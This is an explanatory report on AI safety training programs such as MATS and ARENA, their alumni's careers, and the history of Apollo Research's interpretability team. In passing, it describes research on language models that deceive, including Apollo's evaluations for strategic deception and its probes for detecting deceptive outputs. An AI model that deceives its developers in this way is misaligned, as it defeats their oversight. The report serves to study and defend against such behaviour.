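# From AI safety training programs to new interpretability organizations

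## How training programs prepare people for interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, explains a neural network's behavior by examining its internal computations. Since 2022, many newcomers have entered the field through short training programs, above all MATS (formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a mentored AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley and London. MATS reports 631 participants since late 2021, across all branches of AI safety. Some who studied interpretability later worked alone on grants or joined companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others founded or joined small organizations created between 2023 and 2025.

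A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the procedure the finished model follows, so its developers can see what it does without knowing how it does it. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the field as the attempt to work out why models do what they do and how they do it. A researcher feeds text into a model, records the intermediate values (its activations) and looks for patterns that track some concept, such as whether a statement is false. The researcher then alters the pattern to see whether the output changes, since a pattern can accompany a behavior without causing it. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property off the activations.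 A sparse autoencoder is a more elaborate tool, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will mean something to a person. Some researchers also trace circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behavior. Researchers disagree about how far to take this work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward tasks on today's models that show whether a method helps with a safety problem.

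Much of this work can be done without a large computer or an employer. Several companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download these models and inspect every activation, which outsiders cannot do with a model offered only as an online service. Small models are enough for a paper. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, two fellows whose work appears on MATS's list of publications, studied transcoders with Nanda. A transcoder is a wider substitute for one dense layer of a model. Only a few of its units are active for any given input, so a researcher can trace which ones contribute to a behavior. The three trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, all of which fit on a single rented graphics processor, and found them at least as faithful and as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders. Another fellow, Niels uit de Bos,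 worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso to test three published circuits by searching for the inputs on which each behaved least like the full model. Two of the three behaved differently from the full model even on ordinary examples of the task they were supposed to explain. Findings from small models may not carry over to the largest ones, whose parameters their developers mostly keep private.

### One fellow's path through MATS

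MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort as its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. Mentors work in streams, each with its own research agenda. Nanda led one, and Arthur Conmy, also of Google DeepMind, led another that measures interpretability techniques against simpler baselines on safety problems.

According to the notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), applications for Neel Nanda's MATS stream closed on December 23, and about 32 candidates then entered a five-week online exploration phase, from which only some would continue. In recent rounds, Nanda has asked applicants to spend around 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS staff who reviewed the winter 2023-24 cohort, describe an earlier run of the online phase. For three weeks,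 trainees attended lectures, watched Nanda do research live, discussed papers and programmed in pairs. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs. Nanda then picked 10 of the 30 trainees, mainly on how the sprint had gone, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects in the main program.

Most other applicants go through a general process. In the round that closed in September 2026, MATS asked applicants to describe their background, provide written answers and two references, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance in the empirical track, which includes interpretability, take one or two more assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. They then apply to specific streams and rank them. Mentors read these applications, often hold interviews or set their own work tests, and rank the applicants.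 MATS matches the two sets of rankings to decide its offers.

Competition for places at MATS has been strong for years. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 461 people applied for summer 2023, 69 entered a preliminary training phase and 60 reached the research phase. One mentor accepted nobody. MATS says it filters so strictly because mentors' time is limited, and it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

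The MATS research phase lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, usually in Berkeley and otherwise in London. A fellow chooses a project with their mentor, meets the mentor for at least an hour each week and exchanges messages between meetings. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager on the MATS staff. When MATS piloted this role in 2023, the manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute it needed and whether the fellow had feedback for the mentor, then sent the mentor a summary. The median fellow in winter 2023-24 estimated that research management increased the amount of work they got done by 10%, but there was no comparison to check this against. The median fellow in that cohort also left with five new professional connections and five potential collaborators, which matters for anyone who later wants to start an organization.

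About halfway through, the fellow submits a research plan. In past cohorts, the plan had to name the danger from AI that motivated the project, explain how the research might reduce it, and lay out concrete steps. The phase ends with a presentation at the Fellow Symposium. In 2023 and early 2024, fellows gave ten-minute talks to other fellows and local researchers, and 52% of the winter cohort's talks featured interpretability. MATS staff thought interpretability's share was too high. In the online discussion of MATS's winter review, they put it at 44% of that cohort's research and aimed for 35% the following summer.

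According to MATS, summer 2026 fellows received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget, along with housing, meals and travel. For summer 2027, the program offers a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 compute budget. The new stipend matches the monthly rate from summer 2023, when fellows earned $40 an hour, or roughly $6,400 for four full weeks. MATS lowered the rate to $4,800 a month the following winter, after 85% of alumni who responded to a survey said they would have accepted it, and the savings funded about 18 more fellows. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was flawed because it could not reach people whom a low stipend had kept from joining.

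Twelve weeks is seldom long enough to finish a paper, so fellows can apply for an extension, now 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who do. They continue in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with less of their mentor's time and more freedom. When MATS surveyed and interviewed fellows from its four-month extension in 2024, almost all said they had stayed because their research had only just gained momentum, and about 75% had published a paper, a blog post or code by the end. Those fellows generally had to get their own funding from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of AI safety work. MATS now pays for extensions, and fellows who extend after the winter 2027 program will receive $7,680 a month, according to its call for applications. A fellow who gets the longest extension can do research for more than a year before needing a grant or a job.

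### Programs that teach and programs that supervise

MATS supervises research and expects fellows to pick up most skills along the way, while ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches skills directly. It is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London on machine learning engineering, and its exercises include building a small language model from scratch and applying standard interpretability techniques to it. The ninth edition ran from October 5 to November 6, 2026, with an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks. ARENA is often a first step, and several of its alumni have gone on to MATS or to one of the London research programs.

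The PIBBSS fellowship, run by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), pairs neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and others with AI safety mentors for three months to work on a project that combines their field with AI safety. The summer 2026 fellowship in London paid $4,000 a month plus housing support. PIBBSS is now running its first winter cohort in Cape Town, with about 20 researchers.

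Two more London programs, LASR Labs and Pivotal, resemble MATS on a smaller scale. Both work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office they share with ARENA. LASR Labs participants do supervised research full-time and aim to publish academic papers; half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort got into NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Pivotal fellows spend nine weeks working with an external mentor, meeting one-to-one every week, and the program can fund strong projects for up to six more months.

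### Three destinations

Alumni who want to stay in interpretability have three main options outside a university: independent research, a frontier lab or a new interpretability organization.

An independent researcher has no employer and usually lives on short grants. Nobody is obliged to supervise the work, although a former mentor may keep giving advice. The researcher pays for compute from the grant and is largely limited to open models and whatever AI companies sell to the public, but is free to choose the research question. The main drawback is income. In the survey of the 2024 extension, most of the fellows considering this path worried about its stability, and some mentioned the cost of compute and their dependence on grants. MATS is about to offer an intermediate option, a Residency with its next intake in early 2027. Each resident agrees on a research schedule with the staff and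 can have an office and a partner to report to.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They offer experienced colleagues, a steady salary, direct access to their models and far more compute than a grant would buy. In the 2024 discussion on MATS's review, Nanda argued that some safety research is possible only with that access, and that the labs are better places to learn engineering. He acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, but that bias doesn't undermine the point about access. Jobs at the labs are hard to get, however. At least 60% of the 16 fellows who answered the 2024 extension survey worried about technical readiness, including demands for three to five years of engineering experience. Employees also have less say over the research agenda than people on grants.

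A new interpretability organization here means a nonprofit or company founded between 2023 and 2025 that had interpretability as a main line of work at the start. Recruits get colleagues who work on the same problem every day and a salary for as long as the organization's funding lasts. The founders supervise them, and may be only a few years ahead of them in their careers. The amount of compute available depends on how much money the founders can raise, and staff work on open models unless the organization has an agreement with a lab.

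The risks are greater for founders. In 2024, Nanda was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations, because succeeding is hard and experience makes it easier. Another participant in the discussion thought that $300,000, enough to run a team of about three for nine months, would be fairly easy to raise. The reply was that this was on the low side, and that many alumni with their own projects were struggling to find enough money. Neither gave figures on how many had tried and failed, so the exchange shows that funding was a worry but not how often a lack of it ended projects.

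Six organizations fit the definition and have links to the training programs. MATS lists four of them (Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Laboratories) among the startups its alumni co-founded. A fellow also co-founded Decode Research, which MATS describes as building interpretability tools. The sixth, the company Goodfire, has hired alumni. Researchers from Apollo, Decode and Leap co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved questions, with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

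Apollo Research is the least clear-cut member of the group because from the start it combined interpretability with model evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it will deceive or otherwise misbehave. So its size and budget are a poor guide to how much interpretability research it supported.

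## What alumni surveys show about later jobs

MATS publishes more about its alumni's careers than ARENA or PIBBSS does, but it mostly counts those working in AI safety without separating them by research field or employer. Its most detailed results come from a survey, conducted in early and mid-2024, of alumni from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied.

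### The 2024 survey

About 35 of the 72 respondents (49%) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and about 21 (29%) said they were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose AI capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. About 15 people were in other situations. The job descriptions that MATS quotes include starting graduate school at Oxford, working at a for-profit AI safety startup, and doing a postdoc on unrelated topics while pursuing alignment in their spare time.

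The largest category is very broad. When a reader asked whether it included safety jobs at the big AI companies, MATS staff replied that people on those companies' safety teams had generally chosen it. A safety researcher at Anthropic, an employee of a three-person nonprofit and a summer intern could therefore all have chosen it. The staff added that the survey data was incomplete, so they were looking up each alumnus's employer from public information and would share the results separately.

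MATS corrected the capabilities figure after first reporting it as 7%, or five people. Two of the five had not finished a program within the survey's period, and two more had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting the two late replies would make the figure 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because it left out other late replies as well. MATS lists the three jobs as one on the pretraining team at Anthropic (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model), one combining pretraining with alignment there, and one at an incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety.

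In the same survey, 54% of respondents said they had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. MATS does not say how many gave details, so the two percentages cannot be multiplied to get a hiring rate. If all 39 or so people who got past the first round gave details, 25 of them accepted an offer, about a third of all respondents. If fewer gave details, the number of known acceptances is lower.

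Some independent researchers were probably still looking for a job. Of all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help and 46% wanted more connections to research collaborators. One wrote that living on short-term grants was too stressful, and another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". MATS noted, without giving a number, that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue in research.

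### The alumni who did not reply

If the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not answer. The survey cannot show what those 85 were doing, but it does limit the possible share of all alumni in any category. That share is lowest if none of the 85 belonged to the category and highest if all of them did.

| Situation in 2024 | Respondents | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of all alumni | Highest possible share of all alumni |
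|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 35 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 | 29% | 13% | 67% |
| AI capabilities | 1 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 55% |
| Anything else | 15 | 21% | 10% | 64% |

The true figures are unlikely to lie at either end of these ranges. People who have left AI safety have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the share of alumni still in the field is probably lower among all 157 than among the 72. The direction of the error is harder to guess for independent research. Alumni whose grants are about to run out may be more likely to answer MATS than those busy at companies, which would make 29% too high. But independent researchers who have lost touch with the community may also not answer, which would make it too low.

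Selection also happens before the program starts. MATS is so selective that many of its fellows might have found work in the field anyway. Measuring the program's effect would require a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS instead asked alumni, and 78% of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure combines the weaker answer, "possibly", with "probably".

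Founders who responded to the MATS survey gave different answers about what would have happened without the program. One respondent said that Apollo Research would not exist without it. The respondent who founded Timaeus found the question very hard, but thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, more than a year later.

### A follow-up of fellows from 2024

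A smaller study comes closer to recording where alumni went on to work. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows from its spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Most of them had attended the winter 2023-24 program, where interpretability was a major topic, so the group probably included many interpretability researchers.

Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were in PhD programs. Three had no paid work. One was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety, and one had co-founded Decode Research. MATS gives two figures for people employed by existing organizations. It counts 6% (one person) at technical safety organizations and about 17% (three people) at "established orgs", a wider group that it does not define.

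Most of the fellows had hoped to work at a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and then did. Several tried and failed, and at least one fellow without work had been aiming for a lab. One fellow did join a frontier lab, in a technical job unrelated to safety. Some of those doing independent research were also looking for permanent positions.

Eighteen people is a small sample, and the other half of the cohort may have done better or worse, although MATS says the results matched what its staff had heard informally. Five months is also a short time to find a research job, so the study is better evidence of what happens just after the funding ends than of where people eventually settle.

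### MATS's totals for 2025 and 2026

MATS's more recent figures cover many more people in much less detail. In its call for applications to the winter 2026 program, which closed on October 2, 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety or security startups that were still active.

The next call, for summer 2026, was less specific about which alumni its figures covered. MATS said it had supported 446 fellows over four years, about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded startups. Both percentages may still have described only people who had graduated before 2025, but a reader who had not seen the earlier announcement would naturally take them as shares of all 446.

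By autumn 2026 the first figure had fallen from 80% to 75%. MATS's page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* applies the new figure simply to "alumni", while its application page for winter 2027 specifies alumni from before 2026. The new figure includes the 2025 fellows, many of whom had only recently finished an extension or started looking for work, which could explain the drop. But the announcements do not explain how MATS classified each person, so some earlier alumni may also have left the field.

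Ten percent of 446 is about 45 people, which is a rough upper limit on the number of founders at the time because the percentage originally applied to a smaller group. Several founders can share one startup, and the startups work across all of AI safety. PRISM Eval, for example, built an automated system for provoking bad behavior from AI models, which doesn't require studying their internal workings.

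In its 2025 call, MATS stated that more than 200 of its pre-2025 alumni worked at "Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more", which is the closest it comes to a count by employer. The figure combines three frontier labs, a government institute, a think tank, several nonprofits and other employers it doesn't name. The 2026 website lists many more employers, including Goodfire, but doesn't give the number of alumni each one hired.

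### The 2025 survey and its puzzling table

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and published an analysis in 2026. It analyzed 106 of the 123 replies, leaving out people whose latest program was too early for MATS to have their application data. If the survey went to all of the roughly 450 people who had taken part by then, about 27% answered, down from 46% in 2024. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged, successful alumni and treats the results as an upper limit on the program's impact.

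A table in the analysis lists between 83% and 100% of each group of fellows under "AI safety org" and between 50% and 100% under "frontier lab". These percentages correspond to 101 and 86 of the 106 respondents, so at least 81 people would have to be in both columns. The written summary beneath the table gives a different range, with 50% to 80% or more of respondents working at an AI safety nonprofit or company.

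The frontier lab column must either count something broader than current jobs at frontier labs or contain a mistake, so it would be wrong to quote it as the share of alumni whom frontier labs employ. It includes 31 of the 33 respondents from the summer 2025 program and its extension, who were still funded by MATS or had barely finished when the survey went out. It also includes all four respondents from the 2024 extension, where the earlier follow-up of 18 fellows had found one person at a frontier lab, though those four could have found such jobs since then.

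When asked how MATS had helped them, respondents most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The summary's conclusion that skills came up less often than networks and credentials is true only if the last three answers are added together.

### Other programs' figures

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of each bootcamp, which is too early to learn where they end up working. At the end of the fourth edition, in October 2024, ARENA reported that four of 33 participants had full-time AI safety jobs and 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to. Eight people had confirmed offers at the end of the fifth edition, but ARENA says most of them already had the offer when they arrived. After the sixth, ARENA reported that four people had offers and 23 were applying or planned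 to apply.

ARENA's seventh edition finished in February 2026 with 29 participants. Four were in the middle of a hiring process, and one of them told ARENA that the opportunity came directly from attending. Another 24 were applying or intended to apply. Interpretability was the favorite part of the course for 15 participants, compared with five for reinforcement learning, and participants' average confidence in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10. These numbers suggest that many participants would like to work in interpretability, but they don't show how many found a job in it.

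PIBBSS's review of its 2024 fellowship describes Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher who moved into AI safety and studied which entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary tend to become active together. Another fellow, Agustín Martínez Suñé, received a postdoc offer as a direct result of the program. In 2026 PIBBSS said that more than 73 alumni had gone on to government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research, but did not say how many went into each.

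*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the broadest count and comes from outside the programs. Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is similar to MATS's own figure, but it has a similar bias because the dataset covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter suspected that people who leave the field are more likely to drop MATS from their profiles. Clay produced the employment results quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment about what counted as AI safety, and describes them as a rough indication.

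The nonprofit result is a poor guide to interpretability jobs. Several of the nine fellowships train people for policy or journalism, where nonprofits are common employers, and the new interpretability organizations include both companies and nonprofits. Clay separately estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Many of the labs' interpretability researchers probably work on those teams, so the estimate excludes them.

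Some alumni go on to another program before they look for a job. In Clay's data, 15 of the 218 MATS fellows did another fellowship afterward, and 33 had done one before. Seven people moved directly between MATS and ARENA, in either direction.

### Were new organizations the usual route?

The published totals don't show what share of interpretability fellows joined new organizations, because they don't include how many fellows studied interpretability or how many of those went to work at such an organization. Suppose that 40 of every 100 alumni studied interpretability and that 80 of the 100 still work in AI safety. Anywhere from half to all of the interpretability group could still work in AI safety, depending on how many of the 20 who left had studied interpretability. Those who stayed could all be at Google DeepMind, all at startups or all on grants.

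A fellow's research topic also doesn't reliably predict their later field. Jesse Hoogland, who now runs Timaeus, was in a MATS stream on deceptive AI when he became interested in how models develop during training, which led to an interpretability research agenda. Counting interpretability researchers by their MATS stream would miss him and wrongly include anyone who studied interpretability at MATS and then joined Apollo to run model evaluations.

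The available evidence gives little support to the idea that most interpretability fellows went to new organizations. When MATS asked the winter 2023-24 cohort which employers interested them, the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Few of the 18 extension fellows who were followed up had got what they wanted by the end of that year, and the most common alternatives were independent research and a PhD. Only one had founded a new interpretability organization, and at most three had joined established organizations of any kind. More fellows may have joined new organizations later, as those organizations grew and people's grants ran out.

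The only count limited to interpretability comes from one mentor, Nanda. He wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025) that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and that seven program alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. If all seven were among the 50, that is 14%, a substantial share given how hard these jobs are to get. The share may be unusually high because Nanda runs a team at one of the labs and one of the seven, Arthur Conmy, works for him. Two more alumni led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Nanda did not say where the others had gone.

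## Apollo Research: a nonprofit founded by a MATS alumnus that lost its interpretability leader

Marius Hobbhahn joined MATS's winter 2022-23 cohort while finishing a PhD on Bayesian machine learning in Tübingen and working part-time for the research group Epoch. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, mentored him. Hobbhahn published several blog posts on interpretability, including one on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. According to the CV on his website, his Epoch fellowship ended in April 2023, and he became co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research the following month.

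Apollo Research announced its founding on May 30, 2023, describing itself as a London organization that would test AI models for strategic deception, in which a model hides that it does not share its developers' aims. The founders expected that a sufficiently capable model could fool any behavioral test, so they also wanted to examine models' internal computations. But they thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models. They therefore set up separate research arms for interpretability and behavioral evaluations, and hoped to combine them later.

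Apollo started with a team of eight, which its founders called unusually large. Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Lucius Bushnaq was a research scientist and Dan Braun was lead engineer. These three formed the core of the interpretability arm. Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer worked on evaluations, and Chris Akin ran operations. Beren Millidge, also on the starting team, soon left on good terms for another opportunity.

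Most of Apollo's early money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $1,535,480 in June 2023. Its grant page, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023), mentions interpretability and the detection of deception as the focus. In a funding application that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, the founders disclosed about $500,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from smaller donors. The total was enough to pay the existing team for roughly a year, but not to hire everyone they wanted. Rethink Priorities, an established nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor so that Apollo could receive donations before it had its own charitable status.

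### Would Apollo exist without MATS?

Hobbhahn wrote in a testimonial on MATS's website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let "many of us" watch one another's research progress before committing to anything. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) advised others to work together in groups of two to five for half a year on independent funding, then either expand or disband. He thought MATS was a great environment for such a trial.

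MATS chooses which testimonials to publish and uses them to attract applicants. Hobbhahn may well also be the alumnus who told MATS in its 2024 survey that Apollo would not exist without the program, so the two statements should not count as separate evidence. Still, he knows how he met his colleagues, and the reason he gives is specific enough to check against their careers.

Those careers suggest that some of the trust came from elsewhere. Sharkey and Braun had both been research engineers at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Sharkey worked there on sparse autoencoders, and Braun's *About me* lists sparse coding, the closely related mathematical idea, among the topics of his work there. Bushnaq, a physicist, entered the field in spring 2022 through AI Safety Camp, a program that tries to work without established mentors. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, he recalled that the project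 he began at the camp ran for two more years, first on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo. He thought that without the camp he would probably have taken at least a year longer to find a job in AI safety, if he found one at all. He wrote elsewhere that MATS could not have replaced the camp for him.

None of the three lists a MATS fellowship. They could still have met Hobbhahn around the program without enrolling, by visiting an office or knowing its fellows, and his "many of us" may also refer to the evaluations staff. But according to Apollo's announcement, many of the starting members had worked together before, and Sharkey and Braun probably did so at Conjecture.

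A MATS connection also helped Apollo raise money. Hubinger gave it $100,000 through Manifund, which lets selected individuals hand out donors' money. He disclosed that Hobbhahn had been his MATS mentee and wrote that he was confident Hobbhahn could carry out the agenda. Tristan Hume, another Manifund grantmaker, added $200,000, citing Hobbhahn's and Sharkey's published research and its contribution to Anthropic's interpretability work. Hubinger's grant was about 4% of the roughly $2.5 million total from these sources.

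The Open Philanthropy grant was much harder to replace. In the comments on Hobbhahn's 2023 essay, Ajeya Cotra wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy primarily funding technical safety research. She also wrote that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for supporting the same person's training or career change. A team that had met at MATS but lacked experienced researchers might not have met that higher bar.

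Hobbhahn's claim is believable if it is about Apollo as an organization, led by him and working on both evaluations and interpretability. It is weaker as a claim about the interpretability research, because Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq had the relevant skills and some of their ideas before Apollo existed, and they might have continued that work elsewhere.

### Who joined the interpretability team

In August 2023, Apollo Research advertised for interpretability and evaluations staff to start between September and November. Bushnaq and Braun were running the interpretability work day to day, with guidance from Sharkey. Four more researchers appear on the team's later publications. The table gives the earliest public record of each person at Apollo, so the later four may have started some months before the dates shown.

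| Researcher | Before Apollo | Training program | Earliest record at Apollo | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture | None listed | May 2023 | Goodfire |
| Dan Braun | Conjecture | None listed | May 2023 | Goodfire |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Research on grants | AI Safety Camp | May 2023 | Goodfire |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Astronomy PhD, Cambridge | MATS | May 2024 | FAR.AI, then Google DeepMind |
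| Jake Mendel | Independent research | None listed | May 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | Not established | Not established | May 2024 | Not established |
| Bilal Chughtai | Not established | Not established | January 2025 | Not established |

The May 2024 dates come from AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)*, which lists authors for Apollo's one-year update and an interpretability paper. Chughtai's date comes from the affiliations in the review by Sharkey and colleagues.

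Heimersheim is the only one of the seven with a MATS fellowship on record, and that record is just one line in a third-party company directory, The Org's *Stefan Heimersheim*, which describes the fellowship as brief. People often leave short programs off their biographies, so the number could be higher. Even so, Apollo, which is led by a MATS alumnus, filled much of its interpretability team with people who had learned the work in a company, on grants or in a different program.

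In September 2023, with Apollo's first hiring round still open, Hobbhahn estimated that the applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. He also knew MATS fellows he considered hirable who were struggling to find full-time work. He hoped that at least half of each cohort would one day get a job immediately after the program, but wrote that the field was not close to that. He acknowledged that he was biased because he had just started an organization.

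### Taking a network's parameters apart

The team's most ambitious project grew out of dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders, which Sharkey had helped develop. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into patterns, but finding a pattern for "cat" does not explain how the model identified a cat in a picture, or prove that the model uses the pattern. For example, a researcher might find separate patterns for sitting and standing cats that do not affect what the model does next. Sharkey wanted to break up the model's parameters instead, because they carry out the computation.

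In an interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Daniel Filan, 2025), Sharkey said the method came from his own doubts about sparse autoencoders and Bushnaq's more theoretical ideas about how to decompose a network. Braun, Bushnaq and Heimersheim were joint first authors of the resulting paper, and Mendel and Sharkey were co-authors.

The method treats all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers, θ, and searches for a set of components of the same length that add up to it:

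θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component should correspond to one mechanism, a part of the network that does a particular job. Many different sets of components add up to θ, so training adds two conditions. Each input should use as few components as possible, and each component should be simple. Without the simplicity condition, a single component containing the entire network would qualify despite explaining nothing, because it adds up to θ and every input uses only one component.

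To train the components, the researchers first run the network on an input and calculate how sensitive the output is to each parameter, which gives an approximate score for how much each component mattered. They run the network again with only the few highest-scoring components and adjust these to bring the output closer to the original. They measure a component's simplicity by adding up the ranks of its matrices. A matrix's rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which it acts on its input. Sharkey told Filan that the team was not fully happy with this definition of simplicity but considered it reasonable.

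The method needed a lot of memory because every component is as large as the original network, so 100 components take up 100 times the memory. Nathan Labenz, who later interviewed Sharkey for The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, noted that training succeeded only with carefully chosen settings, and that the scoring step could give a crucial component a low score. This happened when small changes to the component no longer affected the output, even though removing it would have.

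By December 2024 the team had spent six months on the technique, about twice the length of the main MATS program, and had tested it only on toy models designed to have a known right answer. The team spent part of that time challenging the method's theoretical assumptions. A lone researcher on a short grant would have struggled to justify working that long without a usable result, and the project needed Braun's engineering as much as Bushnaq's theory. Apollo published the paper in January 2025.

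### Detecting deception with probes

In the second project, which had a more immediate use, the team trained probes to recognize when a language model was being deceptive. A probe that works on simple examples may fail when the model is acting as an agent on a long task with tools, so the researchers wanted to know whether theirs would work in such realistic cases. In their preliminary results from December 2024, the probes looked useful as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough alone.

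Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn released the paper in February 2025, and ML Anthology's *Heimersheim, Stefan* lists it among that year's papers at ICML, a major machine learning conference. The project suited Apollo's two research arms because testing a deception probe requires situations in which a model actually deceives, and the evaluations team specialized in designing those.

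### Apollo's plans in December 2024

In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research said it wanted to enlarge its interpretability team, which broke up soon afterward. Hobbhahn, Sharkey and their two co-signatories argued that most interpretability research outside the frontier labs followed the same directions as research inside them. They wanted Apollo to become a center that chose its own directions, improved interpretability methods and looked for their flaws, and they were seeking a large funder for it.

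One such funder, a philanthropic donor they did not name, had already commissioned Apollo to design a program to support the whole field. Sharkey's review of the field's open problems began partly as a survey for that proposal.

Apollo as a whole had hired five full-time staff in six months, all of them its first choices. The update did not give the number who joined the interpretability team, which had just lost Mendel. He moved to Open Philanthropy in November 2024, according to the funder's *Jake Mendel*, and now works on special projects there. Open Philanthropy has since been renamed Coefficient Giving.

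Apollo kept close to its budget, but its funding was short-term. Its spending in each of the first three quarters of 2024 was within 3% of the budget, and it had kept enough money for nine months on average, against a minimum of six. It was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring donations of at least $1 million. Its leaders wrote that fundraising had taken a meaningful amount of their time away from research and management, and that this was the one problem from the previous year's update they had not solved. They also wanted to raise salaries.

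A nine-month reserve is poorly suited to research like parameter decomposition, which was still limited to toy models after six months of work. But a shortage of money didn't necessarily end the project. By then Apollo had commercial income as well as donations, and its leaders expected the interpretability work to continue.

### Why the team broke up

In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution on August 27, 2025, Sharkey said "we figured" it was probably better for Apollo to "double down on the evals side of things". That left his team, which mainly did interpretability, "a bit in the lurch", though he said everyone agreed it was the right step. He, Braun and Bushnaq went to Goodfire, where they continued the work on parameter decomposition.

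The decision probably dates from the first half of 2025. Sharkey and four other members of the team still listed Apollo as their affiliation in the review published in late January. By June 3, when Filan released his interview, Sharkey had "recently left" Apollo and was at Goodfire.

Sharkey did not explain why Apollo preferred evaluations. Funders may have preferred them too, or the leaders may have concluded that evaluations would reduce risk sooner. As a departing co-founder who still supported Apollo and remained somewhat involved in it, he had little reason to air any disagreement.

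Sharkey's reasons for choosing Goodfire are clearer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had introduced two of its founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other, and that the company felt like a natural fit. Labenz suggested that Goodfire's $50 million fundraising round must have helped, since such research needs a lot of computing power and Apollo depended on philanthropy. Sharkey agreed without reservation. Money was therefore part of Goodfire's appeal, but that doesn't explain why Apollo gave up the team.

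Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*. He is the only confirmed MATS alumnus on the team, and he reached a frontier lab after two jobs at smaller organizations. Goldowsky-Dill and Chughtai may have stayed at Apollo for a time in other roles, so the members may not all have left when the team broke up.

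Sharkey and Bushnaq now run a MATS stream in London, where they supervise fellows' projects on reverse-engineering neural networks, according to MATS's page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. They ask applicants for some previous interpretability research but can waive this for an exceptional candidate.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

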